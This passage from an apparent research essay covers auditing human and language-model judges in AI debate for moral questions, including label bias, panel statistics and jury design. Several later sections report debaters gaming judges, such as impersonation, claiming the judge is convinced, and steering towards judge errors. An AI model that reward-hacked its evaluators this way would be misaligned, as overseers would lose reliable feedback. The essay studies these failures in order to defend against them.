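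Carro and colleagues chose topics where people would have less reason to want a particular answer, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever existed. About half of their 507 participants began with a false general belief about the topic. As the first section reported, their judges became more accurate after a debate but not after hearing a single adviser.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The judges who read debates started at 41.3%, below the 50% that guessing would produce, so some of them would probably have done better at a second attempt anyway. The percentages imply that about 92 judges read debates and about 80 heard the adviser. With groups of that size, the final scores of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for the adviser differ by 9 ± 15 points.

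Language models gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief, then measured how often they still judged the specific claims correctly. After debate, their accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. Carro and colleagues also told the models to change their minds if they read strong enough reasons, so the scores partly reflect how each model balanced two conflicting instructions. Being told to believe something is also different from wanting it to be true.

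Carro and colleagues also tested panels. When they combined the human judges' votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked the debate over and 62.2% afterwards.

Discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Without the requirement to agree, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong (25.8% against 17.7%). But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety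 helped.

The most useful finding for moral debates is that people with strong or mistaken priors can still respond to an exchange of arguments. This supports the earlier rule against excluding judges merely for holding an opinion. The panel results also suggest measuring how often judges abandon a minority view during discussion, which requires no answer key. If they do so often, the panel's final agreement is weak evidence that its members independently share a view.

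Neither experiment can show that debate improves moral verdicts, because both rely on an answer key. They also don't separate priors from motives. A sceptic might wrongly reject a claim about vaccines because they dislike the conclusion or because they have read bad sources, and the accuracy figures would be the same in both cases.

### Whether an auditor needs to know the motive

An auditor can often correct an error without explaining it. Removing the party label fixes Tom's verdict whether he is loyal to his party or sincerely thinks it is usually right about ethics. Motives are also hard to establish, and if an auditor tells a judge that she merely wanted a conclusion she sincerely believed, she has good reason to stop trusting the audit.

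The cause of an error helps to predict where the next one will occur. If Tom errs because he believes that patients trust doctors, he will make similar mistakes in debates about placebos or breaking bad news, but not in one about taxes, and good evidence about patients should help to correct him. If he is careless, he may err on any subject. If he is loyal to his party, he may err on any subject that the party takes up, including ones he has never thought about. Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, similarly argues that motives predict partisan differences over new issues on which people have no meaningful prior beliefs, while prior beliefs alone do not.

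The cause of Tom's error also determines who can exploit it. Only the mercy debater gains from Tom's belief that patients are easy to fool, and the honesty debater can answer it with evidence. If Tom is careless, either debater can benefit by learning what he overlooks. If he is loyal to a party, its leaders could change his verdicts from outside the debate just by announcing a position. An institution that relies on many such loyal judges would give those leaders some control over what its AI systems learn.

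The pattern of errors matters for a language model judge too, whether or not it can have motives. If its errors follow a party label across unrelated topics, the auditor should expect them on new topics. If the errors come from one factual mistake, correcting it may be enough. An auditor who has run only a source swap can't yet tell these two cases apart, and should report only that the label changed the verdict, not that the judge had a motive.

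## What to do with verdicts that fail a test

Suppose that when the mercy side carries his party's label, Tom rules that the doctor may lie, and when the honesty side carries it, he rules that the doctor may not. One of these verdicts must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The auditor can average the two verdicts, give them less weight, exclude them, or ask Tom to reconsider. Each option changes how much Tom's values count, as well as how much his party loyalty counts.

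Removing the cause of a failure, when the auditor can, is better than any correction. For example, new judges can hear the doctor debate without party labels. But sometimes the original judges have left and the developer has already paid for the verdicts. Other features, such as wording and speaking order, can't be removed because every debate has them.

### Showing the judge both verdicts

The mildest option is to show Tom both verdicts, without comment, and ask whether he wants to keep the first, keep the second or defend the difference. This assumes he wants to be consistent and can tell which verdict fits his values. But in the experiment on morally equivalent cases, about half the inconsistency remained even after people saw their earlier answers.

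Tom can become consistent by dropping either verdict, and his choice may depend on which one he sees first, so the auditor should randomise the order. Suppose 60% of judges settle on mercy when they see their mercy verdict first, and 40% do when they see it second. The order then determined the outcome for at least a fifth of the judges, whose new verdicts are consistent but unreliable.

This option can also suppress a value that a judge finds hard to explain, because a judge who senses a real difference between two matched cases may disregard it to avoid looking prejudiced. The panel should consider any defence of the difference, as in the joint stage of a matched-case test.

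### Fixing the criteria before the debate

A judge who reconsiders her verdict knowing all the details can pick whichever criterion supports the outcome she wants. In one of the hiring experiments in *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants assessed a male or female applicant for police chief who was either streetwise or well educated. They changed their idea of what the job required to suit the credentials of an applicant of the preferred sex, rather than seeing different strengths in men and women. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

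A judge in the doctor debate could likewise write down beforehand whether patients' trust or a patient's comfort matters more to her, and how likely the lie would have to be to work for her to accept it. These criteria add weights to the relevance list, which covers only what may count. If her verdict departs from these criteria once she has seen the party labels, the auditor can ask why.

Fixed criteria depend on judges knowing their values in advance, and they can keep a judge from using what she learns from the debate. For example, she may not have considered before the debate that a dying man might want to telephone his son. It is best to let her amend the criteria after the speeches but before she learns which party backs which side. The hiring experiments are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works for moral debates, where a judge may already know her party's position.

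### Averaging over swapped versions

If a feature can't be removed, the auditor can present it both ways and average the results. Language model judges often need this for the order of answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports results for eight models on *LLMBar*, a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two answers. When the answers swapped places, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time, and several MiniMax models did so 12 to 15% of the time. More accurate models changed less, but that doesn't make a strong judge safe to use in one order only.

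When a model judge reverses its verdict after the debaters' order is swapped, the auditor can give each debater half a win. This removes the advantage of position only if the bias is equally strong in both orders. Otherwise, the score still favours the side helped by the stronger bias. It also treats every reversed verdict as a tie, which can hide a real preference when the judge's values clearly favour one side.

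### Estimating what a panel thinks

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) offer a way to do better with a panel. They study choices that depend on something irrelevant, such as which option is the default, and their method works even if each person chooses only once.

Suppose 400 people judge the doctor debate. A random half see their own party's label on the mercy side, and 60% of them (P1) rule for mercy. The other half see it on the honesty side, and 45% of them (P0) rule for mercy. The auditor's reasoning below assumes that the label either pushes each judge towards their own party's side or has no effect.

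1. Judges who rule for mercy when the label is on the honesty side have resisted the label, so they would rule for mercy either way. They make up P0, or 45%.
2. Judges who rule for honesty when the label is on the mercy side would rule for honesty either way. They make up 1 − P1, or 40%.
3. The remaining judges follow the label. They make up P1 − P0, or 15%.

Chance decided who saw which version, so the two halves have about the same mix of judges and the auditor can combine the shares. Altogether, 85% of judges are consistent. The share of them who favour mercy is

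P0/(P0 + 1 − P1) = 0.45/0.85 = 53%

With 200 judges per version, the 95% interval is about ±6 points, so the auditor can't tell which side has the majority even among consistent judges.

The 15% who follow the label have values too, but we can't infer them from their verdicts. Before allowing for sampling error, the whole panel's support for mercy is therefore between 45% (if these judges would all favour honesty without the label) and 60% (if they would all favour mercy).

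A simple average of the two versions is 52.5%, which is close to 53% only because the panel is so evenly split. Averaging counts half the label-followers on each side, which pulls the result towards 50%. Goldin and Reck point out that this could defeat a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose a hospital will permit the lie only with 70% support, and 80% of a panel support it under one wording and 56% under another. The average is 68%, so the proposal fails. Among consistent judges, support is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.20), or 74%. Whether to count only those judges is a moral choice, which the hospital should make before it sees the figures.

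### When the estimate goes wrong

The calculation depends on four assumptions.

- The label has no bearing on what judges value. The relevance list has to establish this.
- Chance decides which version each judge sees.
- Consistent verdicts express the judge's values. A judge who ignores party labels but always favours the last speaker would count as consistent, so the estimate removes only the bias that the auditor varied.
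- The label never pushes anyone the opposite way. This would fail if the auditor recorded the label as "Red" rather than "own party", because it would attract Red supporters and repel Blue ones.

Even with the right coding, some judges may lean against their own party to prove their independence. Suppose 5% do. They rule for mercy when their party's label is on the honesty side and for honesty when it is on the mercy side, so the calculation wrongly counts them as consistent. In the example, only 40% would then consistently favour mercy and 35% honesty, and the range for the whole panel would widen to 40–65%. If the auditor can't put an upper bound on the share of such judges, the range is 5–100%, which is too wide to be useful. Judges who waver at random cause a similar problem. With a language model, the auditor can present both versions of many debates and count these reversals directly.

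Consistent judges may also have different values from the rest. Goldin and Reck give two reasons, which carry over to moral debates. A characteristic such as education might affect both a person's values and how easily a label sways them. People may also resist a label only when they care enough to think the question through. If judges who favour honesty feel more strongly than those who favour mercy, they will be over-represented among the consistent judges. Goldin and Reck found such a difference in pension enrolment data, where employees swayed by the default were considerably more likely than the others to want the pension.

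If the auditor knows which characteristic matters, reweighting can help. Suppose half the panel have cared for a dying relative. These judges all rule the same way wherever the label is, and 70% of them favour mercy. Among the others, 50% rule for mercy with the label in one position and 20% with it in the other, so 70% are consistent, and 29% of those favour mercy. The whole panel's figures are still 60% and 45%. Pooling all the consistent judges gives extra weight to the half that has more of them, and puts support for mercy at 53%. Weighting the halves equally puts it at 49%. This assumes that, within each half, the judges who follow the label have the same values as those who don't.

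Another method is to change how easily the label sways people. Suppose the auditor gives a random group of judges more time, and the two figures become 52% and 47%. Only 5% now follow the label, so 10% of judges have become consistent. Consistent support for mercy rose by 2 points and for honesty by 8, which suggests that four in five of these judges favour honesty. The range for the whole panel narrows to 47–52%. This reasoning assumes that extra time doesn't change anyone's values or make anyone less consistent, and extra time may not reduce the label's influence.

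### Giving a verdict less weight

An auditor who still distrusts some verdicts can give them less weight. The UK government's AI Security Institute treats this as an open research question in its *Cognitive Science* agenda, which asks whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to choices that raters are unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The agenda assumes that someone could in principle know how good each answer is.

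In factual debates, more confident verdicts tend to be more accurate. When Carro and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 gave 75.0% accuracy but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. Confidence-weighted voting was also the most accurate of their panel methods.

When a moral question has no agreed answer to check against, a judge's confidence may measure only conviction. Suppose six judges favour mercy with a confidence of 55, and four favour honesty with a confidence of 95 because they believe that lying is always wrong. In a vote weighted by confidence, honesty gets 380 points and mercy gets 330, so the minority wins. This method penalises doubt, which can be a sensible response to a hard question.

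Weighting judges by consistency has a similar flaw, because a judge with an absolute rule never contradicts herself and party loyalty can make Tom more consistent. It is safer to reduce a judge's weight only in the kind of debate where the judge failed a test. Tom's verdicts could count for half when the political parties have taken sides, and fully otherwise. This assumes that his failure will recur, so the auditor should base the reduction on many verdicts.

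### How exclusion can bias a panel

Excluding judges is the strongest option, but it assumes that their verdicts contain little besides the bias and that the remaining judges form a fair panel. Either assumption can be false.

Suppose a panel has 60 judges of one outlook and 40 of another, and the auditor's tests flag 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Excluding the flagged judges leaves 42 and 36, so the first group's share falls from 60% to 54%. If 80% of the first group and 10% of the second favour mercy, among flagged and unflagged judges alike, the exclusions lower support for mercy from 52% to 48% and reverse the panel's majority verdict.

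The first group is not necessarily more biased than the second. Suppose each test flags about 11% of the judges it tempts, and the auditor has written three tests that tempt the first group and one that tempts the second. If the results are independent, the three tests will flag 1 − 0.89³, or 30%, of the first group, and the single test will flag 11% of the second. The difference in the number of tests explains almost the whole gap.

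The auditor should aim the same number of tests at each side, with temptations of similar strength. Supporters of each side can help write the tests that target their opponents. Giving each judge more tests also raises the chance of wrongly flagging a fair one. If each test wrongly flags 5% of fair judges, ten independent tests will flag about 40% of them at least once.

Reweighting can restore the original balance between the groups. Each remaining judge in the first group counts as 60/42, or 1.43, and each in the second as 40/36, or 1.11. In the example, support for mercy returns to 52%. But this works only if the excluded judges had the same values as those who remained in their group. If the auditor knows nothing about the 22 excluded judges, support in the full panel could be anywhere from 37% to 59%. A report should include that range beside the reweighted figure.

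Courts face the same trade-off. Most American courts give each side some peremptory strikes, which let it remove potential jurors without giving a reason. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) explains that a party can use these strikes to leave a minority under-represented. Letting the parties choose jurors instead can over-represent the minority. According to *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (2021), allowing fewer strikes makes juries more representative but makes it harder to exclude extreme jurors.

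The make-up of a jury can affect its verdicts. *Down to the Last Strike* (2025) cites a study by Anwar and colleagues, in which juries from all-white pools were significantly more likely to convict Black defendants than juries from pools with at least one Black member. This held whether or not that person ended up on the jury. An institution that excludes judges should therefore publish the make-up of the panel before and after the exclusions.

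### What a jury cancels and what it averages

If no judge is free of bias, an institution can use a jury and hope that the members' errors cancel out. To see when they do, we can write each judge's total support for mercy as v + b + e, where v comes from the judge's values, b from a bias, and e from random variation on the day. The jury's average support is then the sum of the averages of v, b, and e.

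Random variation shrinks as the jury grows. If e has a standard deviation of 2 for each judge, the average of e across 25 independent judges has a standard deviation of 0.4. Bias shrinks only if the judges have different biases. When equal numbers of Red and Blue supporters lean equally hard towards their parties, the average of b is zero. But if all 25 judges lean towards mercy by 1, the average lean is still 1.

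Values don't cancel in this sense. Averaging Ines's and Lena's views gives a position that neither of them holds, and it is a better estimate only if the institution wants the average opinion of people like them. Adding judges makes that average more precise, but the choice of judges determines whose opinions are averaged.

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), whose theoretical work on judge hacking was mentioned in the first section, argue that diverse juries could help. The likely reason is that a debater can no longer win by exploiting one judge's weakness. In the earlier example, flattery added 20 percentage points to a debater's chance of winning. If only three in ten jurors are susceptible, it adds an average of 6 points to the chance of winning a juror's vote. Voudouris and colleagues also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias.

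Carro and colleagues' results fit that prediction. When most of a panel's copies of Claude Sonnet 4 started with the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three. However, their debaters argued for assigned statements and, unlike a debater being trained, did not search for the jury's weaknesses. These experiments therefore can't show how well a diverse jury resists deliberate exploitation.

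Copies of one language model are especially poor jurors because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates correlations between their errors of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Averaging n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ reduces random error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Seven judges are therefore equivalent to 1.04 independent judges at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.35 at a correlation of 0.7.

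Mixing models doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three juries, each using the median score of several different models, and none reliably beat the best single judge in any test. Without an answer key, though, an auditor of moral debates can't identify the best single judge, so a mixed jury may still be the safer choice.

Every method of combining verdicts implies a jury, even if nobody chose it. *Jury Learning* (2022) makes the choice explicit by letting the people who deploy a model specify whose opinions it should reflect. In its study, content moderators chose juries with more racial, gender and political diversity than the one implicit in a current algorithm. An institution that judges moral debates should likewise state who its jury represents and why.

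### Reporting disagreement as disagreement

If jurors still split evenly after an auditor has removed the party labels, settled the facts and balanced the jury, they may simply weigh honesty and comfort differently. Treating the split as noise and adding jurors until one side leads would then only measure that difference more precisely. An auditor who corrects a moral disagreement as if it were a bias imposes one answer to a contested question. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to human supervision.

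Reporting only the winner also misleads whoever uses the verdict. If 53% of judges favour mercy and the developer gives the mercy debater the whole reward each time, the system learns that the doctor may lie, and the other 47% have no influence on what it learns. Dividing the reward in proportion to the votes would preserve the split. The developer could instead reward only what both camps accept, such as accurate claims and direct answers to objections, and not the conclusion.

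Language models may be poor at showing such splits, since one model gives one verdict. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) questions whether models can stand in for people on matters where people disagree. A developer that wants to know how divided people are should ask them directly.

Even when the judges are split, the doctor has to say something to the patient. An institution can adopt a rule for such cases, for example that a doctor may lie only if 60% of judges agree. This rule favours honesty, so it needs a moral defence. The report should state the rule beside the votes so that readers can distinguish the judges' views from the institution's decision.

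### Judges and debaters who adapt

Corrections change the incentives of people and AI systems. If judges know that the auditor checks for party loyalty by repeating debates with the party labels swapped, a loyal judge can keep notes and copy the earlier verdict. If passing brings more work, the easiest strategy is to apply a simple rule, such as "never permit a lie", without reading the debates. The institution would then have fewer detectable errors, but its judging would be worse.

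The auditor can publish the standards but should keep the test debates private, as with matched cases. Paying judges for their time rather than for passing also helps. Judges may reasonably resent tests they can't see, so they should agree beforehand to unannounced tests.

Debaters are a more serious problem because training rewards them for whatever still wins debates. If the auditor removes the party labels, a debater that used to name Tom's party can learn to use the party's slogans instead. If the auditor removes those too, the debater can learn to mention causes that the party's supporters like.

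Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed such learning on mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses a model's verdicts as the reward.) A model trained without an opponent against a language model judge learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was already convinced. Adding an opponent reduced the problem. With a weaker judge, letting the first debater reply to its opponent raised accuracy almost to the level a standard judge reached without that reply.

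Even so, the judge's verdicts matched the right answers less and less often as training went on, and they deteriorated about as fast with the weaker judge and the extra reply as with the standard judge. An audit done before training is therefore weak evidence of the judge's reliability afterwards. In moral debates, nobody can measure that decline by comparing verdicts with right answers, but the auditor can repeat the source swaps and style tests during training, using transcripts from the latest debaters. If the effect of a party cue grows from 3 points to 12, the debaters have probably found a way to exploit the cue.

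Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains why a low average error rate gives little protection. A judge might err on only 2% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters can steer towards that 2%, and the judge may then err on most of what they ask. Irving proposes letting one debater overwrite a small share, ε, of the judge's answers, so that the other can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers the first debater overwrites.

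The writer Wei Dai asked in a comment how anyone could set ε without true answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers, and that developers could otherwise raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. For moral debates, the first suggestion helps with factual questions and careless mistakes, but not with values. An auditor can still adapt the idea of varying ε into a stress test by asking whether the result would change if 5% of the panel had ruled the other way, which would be enough to overturn a 53% majority.

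### An audit of one panel

Suppose a developer wants to train an AI system on verdicts about the doctor. The developer recruits 600 Red supporters and 400 Blue ones, matching the population it serves, and hires an auditor.

The auditor starts with the relevance list. The developer excludes party labels and speaking order as part of the judging role. A panel with equal numbers from each moral camp excludes the patient's party. Both debaters check that these exclusions leave their arguments intact. They also agree to state in every transcript that the patient has an 80% chance of believing the lie.

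Next, the auditor and the developer set the rules for using the results. The developer will reward a conclusion only if the 95% interval for its support lies entirely above 50%. Verdicts from transcripts with test labels will not count towards that support. The auditor will not exclude any judge for following a label, because each judge will see only one version, so nobody can tell which judges followed it. Each judge then writes down whether trust or comfort matters more in such cases.

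In a trial, each judge reads a different debate about a dying patient, who belongs to the Red party in half the transcripts and to the Blue party in the rest. The difference in differences is 4 ± 13 points, which reveals no double standard but can't rule out a moderate one.

For the main debate, the auditor gives a randomly chosen half of the judges a transcript without labels. The others see their own party's label on one side or the other. The table shows how many rule for mercy.

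| Judges | Own label on mercy side | Own label on honesty side | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red supporters | 66% of 150 | 50% of 150 | 57% of 300 |
| Blue supporters | 44% of 100 | 34% of 100 | 42% of 200 |
| All | 57% | 44% | 51% |

Moving the label changes support by 14 ± 9 points, so this panel would be unsafe to use with party labels. Support among consistent judges is about 50% by Goldin and Reck's method, and the range for all judges who saw labels is 44–57%. The unlabelled result of 51% fits both.

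Without labels, Red supporters still rule for mercy more often than Blue ones, by 15 ± 9 percentage points. The auditor then groups the judges by the priorities they wrote down beforehand. Among those who put comfort first, 80% of Red supporters and 79% of Blue ones rule for mercy. Among those who put trust first, 27% of Red supporters and 22% of Blue ones do. Most of the gap therefore arises because 170 of the 300 Red supporters put comfort first, compared with 70 of the 200 Blue ones. The labels in this debate did not shape those priorities, though party loyalty may have done so long ago.

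A month later, 100 of the judges who saw no labels hear the debate again, and 12 reverse their verdicts. When the auditor shows them both verdicts, 5 point to an argument they had overlooked, and an independent reader agrees that it matters. The other 7 give no reason that bears on the case. The auditor counts each of those 7 reversals as an error unless the judge had called the case a near tie, but leaves the verdicts in the total because the reversals went in both directions.

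The auditor reports an unlabelled result of 51% for mercy, with an interval of 47–55%. The auditor also reports that party labels shifted the verdicts, and that the developer must keep transcripts free of the labels and of any slogans that debaters learn to use in their place. The auditor describes the remaining split as a disagreement about how much comfort and trust matter, and gives the figures for each group. Under the rule fixed at the start, the developer may not reward either conclusion.
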